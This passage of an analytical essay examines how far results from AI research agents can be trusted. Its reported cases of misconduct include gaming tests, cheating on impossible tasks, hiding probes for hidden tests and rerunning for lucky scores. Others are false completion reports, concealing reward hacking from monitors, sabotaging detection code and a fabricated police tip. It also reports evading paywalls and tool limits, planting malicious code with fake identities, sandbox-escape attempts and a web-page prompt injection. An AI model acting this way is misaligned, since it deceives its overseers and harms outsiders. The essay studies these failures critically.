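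An ordered compound and its disordered version can give almost the same X-ray pattern, differing only in a few weak peaks. Suppose the program reports a match 90% of the time when the new ordered compound has formed, and 80% of the time when the known disordered one has. A match then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.125, so it is hardly any evidence of a new material. The robots did make the powder and the instrument did measure it, but the measurement was a poor test of whether the material was new.

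Gerbrand Ceder, one of the project's leaders, accepted that a person could analyse the X-ray data better, but defended the work as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory can do. That more modest claim seems right to me for sample handling, since nobody disputes that the robots ran the experiments.

### Model-directed experiments in biology

Language models have since directed biological experiments, with people or robots doing the bench work. In *Robin* (2025), Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues describe a system that proposed ripasudil, an existing eye drug, for a form of age-related blindness. People ran the experiments, and the drug made retinal cells in a dish better at clearing debris. Showing that the drug treats the disease would require trials in patients.

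In *The Virtual Lab of AI agents designs new SARS-CoV-2 nanobodies* (2025), Swanson and colleagues had a team of agents design 92 small antibodies against the virus that causes COVID-19. Laboratory tests found two that bound better to recent variants. Such antibodies must bind to the virus to work, but binding doesn't guarantee that they would stop an infection.

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks automated more of the experimental cycle in a project they announced in February 2026. GPT-5 designed mixtures for making protein outside living cells, robots tested them, and the model used the results to design the next round. After testing more than 36,000 mixtures, the companies reported a production cost 40% below the previous best. The claim is fairly easy to check because the robots measured the relevant quantity directly, but the companies had shown it for only one protein.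 The best of thousands of noisy measurements is also likely to be partly lucky, so the winning mixture needs to be measured again to establish how good it is.

### The CRISPR-like enzyme system

The most disputed biological result of 2026 came from Anthropic's laboratory. In September, the company announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that Claude had discovered the system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Scientists also first noticed CRISPR, the basis of a widely used gene-editing technology, as an odd pattern of repeated DNA.

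The search concerned reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. *总编辑圈点丨人类仅给出高层检索方向，AI智能体自主发现未知酶系统* (张, 2026), a report in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, describes the steps. About 950 agents worked in parallel for 21 hours and narrowed nearly 200,000 of the enzymes to about 3,500 candidate systems, then to 20. While reading the raw DNA beside an unusual enzyme in a virus that infects bacteria, one agent noticed evenly spaced repeats. It compared them with known families, counted them, searched the literature and passed the case to people for review.

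Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, call the system ART. It consists of the enzyme, a partner gene and a row of repeated units, each about 200 DNA letters long. Human scientists then did the laboratory work and found that the repeats are highly active during infection and produce separate pieces of RNA, so the pattern is unlikely to be inert DNA or a database error.

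Nobody yet knows what the system does. Yoon and colleagues suggest that the different RNAs direct the enzyme, as RNAs do in CRISPR, but activity alone can't establish that. An experiment would have to show what the RNAs bind to, or what changes when someone removes them. 张 reports that Feng Zhang, a CRISPR pioneer, called the work an exciting example of AI agents contributing to biological discovery.

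Other biologists were less impressed. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, describes a widely shared post arguing that spotting an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often easy, and that the real discovery is working out what it does. The enzyme was already known, so the claim of novelty rests on the pattern around it.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist who worked at the University of Copenhagen, disputed that too. He told CNN that ART was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work his team had shared with Claude (Hunt, 2026, *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*). Mestre didn't allege deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read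 them (The Irish Times, 2026, *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*).

The dispute over origin affects how much credit the agents deserve, but it doesn't cast doubt on the existence of the repeats. If the two teams found them independently, each finding supports the other. The session transcripts that Yoon and colleagues examined show Claude recognising the repeats by reading the DNA, which is evidence that it used the data in front of it. Transcripts can also show how much people steered a run, but they can't show everything a model learned in training, so outsiders have to rely on Anthropic's account of its training data.

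### Two research questions and their original authors

Machine-learning research needs no physical laboratory, so an agent can run every experiment itself. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether this is enough to answer an open question. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two papers that were not yet public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model no longer resemble its earlier data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and separate credit for computing. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

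The agents did all the engineering, including repairing crashed machines and running hundreds of experiments, and produced complete papers. Humans only handled logistics, extended a deadline and asked for clearer writing. The researchers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own early approaches, but the agents had abandoned those ideas after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data.

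In the data-detection project, the agent rejected six approaches within fourteen hours and then argued that no detector of the kind could exist. Viet Nguyen, the reviewing author, called this "a huge leap". A negative result is weak evidence against an idea if the test would probably have missed a real effect. Suppose an agent gives an idea a 50% chance of working, and its test gives a positive result 30% of the time if the idea works and 5% of the time if it doesn't. A negative result should lower its belief only to about 42%. If the test gave a positive result for a working idea 90% of the time, a negative result should lower its belief to about 10%.

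The agents reported their experiments honestly, as far as Kirgis and colleagues could tell from the logs and code. The persona agent ran a comparison that showed its main claim was wrong. The other agent saw a result that seemed to reverse its negative finding, checked the statistics and found an error. Subagents, which did smaller jobs for the main agents, misreported results five times, but the main agents had been told to check their work and caught all five errors. This record is much better than the one in *Into the Unknown*, where most papers conflicted with their own files, though two papers are too few for a reliable comparison.

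Feedback from an AI reviewer made the agents' papers more accurate, but the papers still didn't answer the question. The reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds and pointed out many of the faults that the human authors later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. It isn't clear how good the reviewer was, because it never saw a paper that deserved acceptance. The quality of the AI reviewers is also unclear in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026). They rated five papers by a self-directed agent as favourable or borderline for a workshop and low on novelty, but nobody compared their ratings with human decisions.

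The original authors knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of them publicly doubt that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. But the original authors clearly rejected the papers, and a repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in a different scaffold had many of the same problems. That agent used up its budget in just over two days, but it recorded its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative finding as negative.

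### Epoch AI's test of invention

The same model was less candid in a test by the research group Epoch AI. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a task in which agents had to invent a training method as good as one in a recent paper they had never seen. In the published method, SDPO, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access.

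On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement. That figure drops to 15% after adjusting for how much its method slowed training and excluding gains from outside the task's scope. Even the remaining 15% seems to have come from existing methods. Fable's method did not improve performance.

Both models had claimed more. When they stopped making progress, they reran nearly identical training and benefited from the luckier results. If a useless method's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 points above its true level. In its working notes, Fable described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol did not mention its own reruns in its write-up. Both models also wrote at length about mechanisms that did little, and they barely acknowledged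 the earlier work behind them.

Sol reported a negative result plainly in one study and concealed lucky reruns in the other. The setups differed in several ways, but the goals may explain part of the difference in reporting. In the first study, a paper about a failed idea was an acceptable product, whereas in the second the goal was a better score.

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, but neither matched the original. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method, without saying where it came from. Fable 5.1 tried the method and abandoned it after several negative experiments. These two runs tested how well the models could carry out a known idea, so whether newer models could invent a comparable one is still open.

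Agents have done better when the goal was clear and further tests had been held back. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, asked agents running Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten faults in language models, such as deception and excessive flattery. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained a model with it for about half an hour and tried to improve the scores on public benchmarks. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

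An agent that tries many methods will find some that score well by luck, as in Epoch AI's test. Here the best methods also worked on a benchmark held back from the search, in long simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. A lucky score on the original benchmarks would be unlikely to carry over to all of these, so the improvement is probably real. The researchers' eight hours make the comparison with people less certain but don't weaken the evidence that the methods work.

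## When the agent shapes its own test: gaming, selection and training

The held-back tests were informative because the agents could not tune their methods to them. If an agent can affect a result in ways unrelated to whether its claim is true, the result is weaker evidence and may be no evidence.

An earlier example involved an agent that turned half of a test's failures into passes. More generally, let s be the chance that a test passes if the claim is true and f the chance that it passes if the claim is false. Let g be the chance that the agent turns a failure into a pass without making the claim true. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of

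[s + (1 − s)g] / [f + (1 − f)g]

If s is 95% and f is 10%, as for the strong test in that example, turning one failure in ten into a pass lowers the ratio from 9.5 to about 5. Fixing the program doesn't count towards g, because that makes the claim true, but editing the test does, and so does rerunning an unreliable test until it passes. A test that fails at random half the time has a 97% chance of passing at least once in five tries.

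### Passing the tests without delivering the work

An agent can defeat a test without altering it. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked two coding agents to take an interactive data table written in React and rebuild it in Angular; both are frameworks for building web pages. The agents ran in GitHub's Copilot command-line tool, one with Claude Opus 4.7 and the other with GPT-5.5. The instructions required a library of parts that other programmers could use in their own applications. The original program served as the specification, so the agents had no ambiguous wording to misread.

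The researchers had 222 tests that operated the new table in a browser and checked that it behaved like the original. A browser can't display a library by itself, so the tests ran on a demonstration page that the agent should have built from its library. In six runs, the agents had no access to the tests. In the other twelve, they could run the tests as often as they liked and see each test's name and result, but not its code. Half of these twelve runs included a warning to treat the tests as an aid, not the goal.

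Afterwards, the researchers inspected four parts of each table, including sorting and column resizing, to see whether the page used the library or had its own copy of the code. The table lists the three runs in each condition:

| Access to the tests | Claude: tests passed | Claude: parts bypassing the library | GPT: tests passed | GPT: parts bypassing the library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 177, 165, 189 | 0, 0, 0 | 148, 166, 173 | 0, 0, 0 |
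| Yes, with the warning | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 0, 0 | 221, 222, 161 | 3, 3, 0 |
| Yes, without the warning | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 1, 3 | 222, 221, 221 | 3, 4, 3 |

Without the tests, the agents built real but incomplete libraries. With access to them, eleven of the twelve runs scored 221 or 222. In the other, a GPT run, the agent never used the tests and built a real library that passed 161 tests. In seven of the eleven high-scoring runs, the page bypassed the library for at least one part, and the library's version of that part was unused or missing. A near-perfect score was therefore almost no evidence that the user had received a working library.

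To confirm this, the researchers disabled the library code for resizing columns in two programs that had scored 222. GPT's program still passed all 29 resizing tests because its page had its own code. Claude's program, whose page used the library, failed 12 of the 29.

GPT's final messages nonetheless described finished libraries. In one run, it listed sorting, selection and resizing among the parts it had built and reported "222 passed", although the researchers scored the program at 221. But it had written a single file of 1,758 lines and no library.

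Ma and colleagues don't call this cheating, since the tests were fair and the agents couldn't read the tests' code. They argue that the agents fail to check their work as a user would unless somebody supplies the check. In one run without the supplied tests, Claude considered testing its table in a browser but decided that its simpler tests were enough, and the table failed 33 of the 222 tests. Supplying the tests didn't improve the agents' own testing habits. Claude wrote 10 or 11 test files of its own in each run without the supplied tests, and none in the six runs with them.

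The traces leave it unclear whether the agents knew what they were doing. One GPT agent planned to implement "only the behavior the harness can observe", which looks deliberate. But the same agent later described its library as complete, so it may not have noticed what was missing.

The check also had a gap, because it tested the page and not the library. To score the runs without test access, the researchers had to write a small application around each library. Running the tests through such an application from the start would have exposed an unused library. With 18 runs on one task, the study can't show how common the problem is, but the code shows that it occurred.

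### Tasks that no honest program can pass

Researchers can measure more blatant gaming by making honest success impossible. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) alters the tests for ordinary programming tasks so that no program can follow the instructions and still pass. Any pass therefore indicates cheating, such as editing the tests or writing special cases for them. An honest agent would fail and report the conflict.

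GPT-5, the strongest model tested, cheated on 54.0% of the tasks in one version based on SWE-bench, even though the researchers had worded the prompt to discourage cheating. Models cheated less on tasks from LiveCodeBench, a set of shorter programming problems. More capable models generally cheated more, but Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older, less capable Claude Sonnet 3.7.

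If an agent gamed 54% of the failures on the strong test above, the likelihood ratio of a pass would fall from 9.5 to about 1.7. That estimate is probably too pessimistic for ordinary tasks, where an agent can often fix the program after a failure. It is more realistic for tasks that are too hard for the agent, which are also the ones where a user most needs to know whether a pass is real.

### Cheating by newer models

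These models are more than a year old, but newer ones still cheat. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. It counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids.

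Hidden tests are only useful if the agent can't access them. METR detected cheating at a higher rate in Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated in the same scaffold. On one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

The cheating made it almost impossible to measure what Sol could do. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, the estimated time horizon was:

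- 11.3 hours if METR counted the flagged attempts as failures, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours
- 71 hours if it left them out
- more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes

METR didn't consider any of these figures reliable. None of them shows how Sol would have done without cheating. It might have solved some of those tasks honestly, so the lowest figure may be too low. Leaving out the cheating attempts may remove mainly the hardest tasks, which would make the middle figure too high. METR also cautions that the prompts in its scaffold can affect how often a model cheats.

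OpenAI found similar behaviour in GPT-5.6. The model's system card, as quoted by R&D World, acknowledges "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results".

An agent can game a test and still do good work on it. In *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, a post on the forum LessWrong, three models tried to shorten the time needed to train an image classifier. All three also tried to change what the timing program measured. Claude Fable did this most persistently and ingeniously, and seemed to regard some of its tricks as legitimate. But it also found a new record-setting solution, so somebody had to separate the real improvement from the tricks.

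Original ideas from agents deserve particular suspicion. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) examined 252 of agents' solutions to AI research tasks, each the best of a model's three attempts at a task. Only three (1.2%) still counted as novel after human review. Solutions that departed from standard techniques were more likely to exploit a loophole in the evaluation than to contain a new method that worked.

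An early example came from *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024), a system from Sakana AI that ran machine-learning experiments and wrote papers about them. When some experiments exceeded their time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. It could do this because the limit was in code it was allowed to change.

### Reporting the best of many runs

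An agent can leave every test untouched and still mislead people by choosing which results to report. Suppose it tries 20 useless changes to a program and tests each at the 5% level, meaning that a useless change has a 5% chance of appearing to work. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

A reader who sees only the successful test will think the result had a 5% chance of arising by luck, when the chance that at least one of the 20 tests would pass by luck was 64%. A reader who knew about all 20 could require each to pass at the 0.25% level, to bring the overall chance back to about 5%. Tests that share data are usually not independent, so the chance of a false positive may be lower than 64%, but it is usually still well above 5%.

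Noisy scores have the same problem. If n equally good runs have normally distributed scores, the best one will on average exceed the true level by

n ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx

standard deviations. Here φ is the bell curve of the standard normal distribution, and Φ(x) is the chance that a run scores below x. The excess grows quickly at first and then slowly:

| Number of tests or runs | Chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level | Average excess of the best score, in standard deviations |
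|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0 |
| 5 | 23% | 1.16 |
| 20 | 64% | 1.87 |
| 100 | 99% | 2.51 |

Averaging the same 20 runs would give a much better estimate, with a standard error of 0.22 standard deviations. The extra runs therefore help if the agent reports them all, but reporting only the best does harm.

Trying many methods is still a sensible way to find a good one. Suppose the true quality of the methods varies with variance τ² and the noise in each score has variance σ². If both are normally distributed, then on average the share of the winner's lead that is real is

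τ² / (τ² + σ²)

If the two variances are equal, half the lead will disappear in a fresh test. If all the runs use essentially the same method, τ² is close to zero and almost none of the lead is real.

That was roughly the situation when Sol and Fable reran nearly identical training in InnovationEval, Epoch AI's test of invention. Alfaqeeh and colleagues note that the agents submitted the best result for each dataset. This inflates scores more than choosing a single run does. If 20 equally good runs were scored on four datasets with independent noise on each, the best run's average score would exceed the true level by about 0.93 standard deviations. Choosing the best run separately for each dataset would double this to 1.87.

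The transcripts show that both models recognised that the reruns would falsely inflate their scores, but Owen and Bye leave open whether this was intentional cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. They also point out that the write-ups weren't directly untrue. The scores came from real runs, so a reader who traced each number to its source would not have found the problem without also knowing how many other runs there were.

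An agent can select in the same way by consulting the final test data during development, as happened in 23 of the 135 papers that Lee and colleagues examined. *The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026) describes Sakana's successor to The AI Scientist, which tries to prevent this. The system scores candidate programs with one evaluator and can then test the winner with another. Before the search begins, a judging agent checks that the two evaluators are independent and use separate data. A program that won by luck should lose its advantage on the second evaluation. The second evaluation protects the final score, but agents also draft the evaluators, so a mistaken idea of what to measure could affect both.

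### Training on test results

Developers use test results to train agents as well as to judge them. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a program gives each attempt a reward, and training makes the attempts with higher rewards more likely.

*RLEF* (Gehring, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) applied this to competitive programming. The model wrote a program, saw how it did on a few public tests and could revise it twice. The reward was 1 if the final program passed every test, including private ones, and −1 if it failed any. Because of the private tests, the model couldn't earn the reward by writing special cases for the public ones. Training raised the share of problems solved within three attempts from 27.5% to 40.1% for Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta.

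This kind of training rewards working programs, but not necessarily truthful statements about them. Suppose an agent writes code c and then a final message m, and the reward R(c) depends only on the code. The basic method of reinforcement learning adjusts the model in the direction

E[R(c) ∇ log π(c)] + E[R(c) ∇ log π(m | c)]

where π is the probability that the model gives to an output, and ∇ is the change to the model's parameters that would increase that probability fastest. The first term makes successful code more likely. The second term is zero, because every message that could follow a given piece of code earns the same reward, and the pushes towards different messages cancel out on average. The reward therefore gives the model no direct reason to prefer "one test still fails" to "everything works" when a test has failed.

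The model may still become more or less honest by accident, since the same parameters produce both the code and the message. Transluce suggests that training taught o3 to describe using a code tool even when it had none, which would be an accident of this kind. If a person or another model also rewards the message but can't compare it with the trace, a convincing false report will receive as much reward as a true one.

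### What models learn from rewards they can game

Training makes gaming the tests more likely if gaming earns the reward. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) describes this happening while OpenAI was training a reasoning model on programming tasks. The model learned to end the program before all the tests had run, and to make the testing software skip tests.

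The model often discussed these tricks in its written reasoning. A second model caught 95% of the gaming when it could read this reasoning, compared with 60% when it saw only the actions and final output. The researchers then penalised the model for reasoning about gaming. Under strong pressure, it learned to keep gaming without mentioning it, which made its reasoning less useful as evidence of what it was doing.

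Learning to game tests can also affect how a model behaves elsewhere. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave a model documents describing ways to game tests, then trained it on some of Anthropic's real programming tasks that the researchers knew could be gamed. Once the model had learned to game them, it also behaved worse in other situations. When asked to work on code for detecting this kind of gaming, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of cases. Such sabotage interferes with future evidence about similar models.

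When the researchers told the model during training that gaming was acceptable in that setting, it kept gaming the tests but mostly didn't misbehave elsewhere. They had taught the model the tricks and chosen tasks vulnerable to them, so the experiment shows what this kind of training can do, not how often it happens in practice.

Models can also learn to admit gaming without learning to stop. In *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained models on questions with a cue pointing to a wrong answer that would earn the reward. After ordinary reinforcement learning, 88% of the responses exploited the cue without acknowledging it. The figure was 6% when the researchers had first trained the model to acknowledge such cues. This model still followed the cues but usually admitted it, so a reader of its reasoning could discount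 the answer. This result supports training for truthful reports separately from training for success.

The 2026 evaluations of Sol and Fable can't show whether training caused the gaming, because they tested finished models. Ma and colleagues leave the same question open for the agents that bypassed their own libraries. They suggest varying how much the agents learn from the tests, for instance by giving them only the number of tests passed or only one result at the end. This would help show what kind of feedback an agent can use without making that feedback its goal.

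### The case for learning from experience

The AI researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton are much more optimistic about training on results. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that models trained mainly on human writing will struggle to go beyond what people know, and that agents should learn mostly from the consequences of their own actions. A model trained only on the writing of an earlier age would repeat that age's mistakes, perhaps attributing events to spirits or treating Newton's physics as exact. To correct such mistakes, an agent has to make predictions, act and see what happens.

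One of their examples is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system for proving mathematical theorems. It learned from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated about 100 million more by interacting with a proof checker. A proof checker is close to an ideal test because it accepts valid proofs and rejects invalid ones, however persuasive they look. In the terms used above, f and g are both close to zero. An agent can still prove a different theorem from the one somebody wanted.

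Most tests of programs and most measurements of the world are much weaker than this. Silver and Sutton propose rewarding agents for measured outcomes, such as exam results for an assistant that teaches Spanish, because a person who judges the agent's plans in advance may reject a good idea they don't understand. This would ground the reward in something that happened. But the assistant could raise exam results by teaching the phrases the exam tends to include, much as the coding agents passed the tests without building the library.

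Silver and Sutton recognise that a reward can be wrong, and suggest letting users' feedback change which outcomes the agent pursues. A student who passes the exam but can't order a meal in Madrid could report the problem, and the assistant could learn to give more weight to conversation. The student can notice the problem because ordering a meal is a test that the assistant didn't choose and can't influence. A user who sees only the agent's final message, such as someone who reads "222 passed" but never uses the library, has no such test and may reward the agent for a false report.

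## Contact with the outside world: false evidence in, side effects out

An agent that never tampers with a test can still get a false answer if someone else has tampered with the evidence. The risk is greatest on the open internet, where anyone can publish web pages or software for agents to find. Internet access also lets an agent do damage, because its actions may affect real websites, servers and people.

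### Planted pages and hidden instructions

Suppose an agent looks up whether a certain command is safe. Honest pages are right 95% of the time, whether or not the command is safe, so reading "safe" has a likelihood ratio of 19. If attackers wrote one page in ten, and their pages always label the command safe, the ratio falls to about 6.6. If attackers wrote every page the query returns, the ratio is 1 and the agent learns nothing from the search. Attackers only need to control the results for the questions they care about, so an agent's good record on ordinary searches is a poor guide to how far it can trust a search that somebody wants to corrupt.

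Agents tend to be too trusting here, as Yang, Song and colleagues found when they inserted errors into search results.

A page can also contain instructions. The model receives the user's request and the page as one stream of text, and has to work out which instructions come from the user. In a prompt injection attack, someone writes text that the model will mistake for the user's instructions. *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a researcher asked Claude Code to summarise a web page and got it to run an attacker's code in up to 80% of attempts. Anthropic replied that the agent was working as designed. Because this agent could run commands as well as read pages, even a request for a summary let the page's author influence what it ran.

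### Package names that models invent

If an agent invents the name of a software package, the installation normally fails, which exposes the mistake. An attacker can prevent this failure by registering the invented name. The installation then succeeds, and the agent runs the attacker's code.

In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen and colleagues (2025) measured how often models create this opportunity. They had 16 models write 576,000 samples of code. The average share of named packages that did not exist was at least 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open models. When the researchers repeated a set of prompts ten times, 43% of the invented names appeared every time, so an attacker could find likely names by asking a model.

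These models are old, and newer ones probably invent fewer package names. The rates also measure how often attackers would have an opening, not how often they have used one. An agent can protect itself with a stricter test than whether the package installs, such as whether the official documentation of the project it wants links to that package.

### Correct outputs from counterfeit programs

A package can also do exactly what the agent wanted while doing something else. OpenAI released a program called Privacy Filter that removes personal information from text. Somebody published a copy on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. The copy had the same description and functions, but it also loaded software for stealing information.

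*SINGED* (Xu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for this problem. An agent gets an ordinary request, such as transcribing a recording, and finds three similarly named programs whose code it can read. All three produce the same correct transcript, but one is a counterfeit that also does something forbidden, such as sending data out or reading an unrelated file. The researchers run everything in a sandbox and record which program ran and what that program did.

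The outputs are identical, so their likelihood ratio is exactly 1. Someone who sees only the request and the transcript can't do better than chance at telling whether the agent ran the counterfeit.

In the experiment that varied the order of the programs, every output was correct. The agents ran the counterfeit in 27 of 60 trials (45%) when it came first in the list, and never when it came second or third. A replication found one failure when the counterfeit came second. In a comparison of 20 model releases, Kimi K2.5 ran the counterfeit in 22 of the 25 trials in which it came first.

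The agents seem to have failed mainly because they chose the first program without looking at the others. When the researchers required them to compare all three, the failures disappeared where the extra step was easy to see in the code and fell from 15.7% to 4.2% where it was deeper. Comparison is a good test because an unnecessary step stands out beside two programs that work without it. When the researchers removed the two honest programs, seven releases that had never run the counterfeit ran it in 55 of 175 cases, although they could still read its code.

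A third of the programs in the main experiments were counterfeits, presumably a far larger share than agents encounter in practice. The results show how agents choose between programs, but they don't estimate how often agents run malicious ones outside the experiments.

### Damage during ordinary coding work

Agents can also cause harm when nobody is attacking them. Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, searched 16,586 public problem reports about coding models and tools. Three language models narrowed these to 789, and human reviewers confirmed 547 as safety failures during ordinary use.

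The reviewers rated 326 of the 547 incidents as high severity, meaning that recovery took extensive manual work, or critical, meaning immediate, irreversible harm. Of the 547, 411 degraded systems, 170 lost data and 101 breached security, with some incidents counted more than once. More than 65% happened while the agent was fixing bugs or setting up and configuring systems.

We can't tell from these counts how often agents cause damage, because Hasan and Biswas don't know how many tasks went well, and people are more likely to report serious failures than trivial ones. Bug fixing may also be common in the reports partly because developers often use agents for it.

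A developer asked Claude Code to set up cloud services for a small development dataset. The agent chose a database meant for large companies, at $375 a month, and duplicated services that already existed. The developer found out six months later from a $2,400 bill. The setup should have cost about $30. The agent had never checked the size of the data, the prices or the existing services. These checks would have been lookups with no side effects, so in this case more testing would have reduced the harm.

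Another developer told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to add new code to a live service without changing anything already there. The agent changed a configuration file, and the system failed to start. It then claimed to have undone the change and reported that no differences remained, though some did. It also added a software library without checking that it worked on that service, so the incompatibility was discovered only when the live system crashed while customers were using it, which forced an emergency rollback.

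### Unintended actions on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of incident. Claude models used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, got around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on their web-fetching tool.

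In the best-documented case, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, was inventing example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. On July 18, it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and filled in the tip form. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone near the scene who matched the description, although the page contained no description. The model's instructions prohibited logging in, buying things, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit submitting forms.

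The model made up the tip, as a chatbot might, but this model could send it to the police. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. The police department did not learn of it until Anthropic called almost twelve weeks later, and the department said the delay was unacceptable.

Anthropic found that all the cases had minimal impact, but it has not named the organisations involved, so outsiders can't easily check this. It attributes most of the incidents to what it calls persistence, in which Claude can't complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a summary on a Korean programming forum, notes that the incidents arose in everyday work such as web searches, data collection and scientific analysis. An agent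 that evades a paywall to get data may be trying to base its answer on evidence, so this aim does not prevent side effects and may even cause them.

### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

A more serious incident came from a test of hacking ability. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, asked agents to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. It ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. It switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks and gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools.

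AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of these runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in 44 runs.

In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to complete the exercise by getting malicious code into a real open-source project. It created false identities to pressure one of the maintainers into approving the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier messages to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no real-world harm, but noted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it. Its security team noticed the activity from unusual network traffic and stopped all the runs within an hour.

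One agent's side effects became evidence for later agents, which found and used the messages and accounts it had left on the code-sharing site GitHub for any agent working on the same challenge. The runs were therefore not independent, so 9 in 43 is a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 would behave this way.

AISI had made some tasks harder by mistake, so agents wrongly believed no permitted solution existed. It also hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues that talk of AI "going rogue" hides the human decisions behind such incidents, since people asked these systems to hack and gave them the means. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the safety organisation Apollo Research, is more worried that agents from several developers keep choosing unauthorised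 routes when those routes look useful.

The evidence supports part of each view. The open connection made the attacks possible, but Mythos 5 also acted this way in some runs where it had everything it needed to solve the task properly.

### Mistaking real people for a simulation

An agent can be wrong about whether a target is real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the AISI incident in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the test. Models from other developers did similar things, though less prominently.

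Some earlier agents had a better excuse. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which a testing partner told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, although a configuration mistake had left it connected. The models attacked real systems. One uploaded a malicious software package to a public index, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company's website in four runs, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

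Suppose such an agent is 99% sure that its surroundings are simulated, because its instructions say so. It then sees something that is 50 times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. By Bayes' rule, it should still be about 66% sure that it is in a simulation. That belief is reasonable, but the agent shouldn't act on it, because a one-in-three chance of attacking a real company is far too high.

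Better beliefs may not be enough either. In the recreated incident, Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) suggests that training on tasks that reward cheating can contribute to such recklessness. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments where models had cheated or could cheat. In simulated tests, this model tried to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. Before this training, the same model did nothing so severe, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models.

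### Physical laboratories

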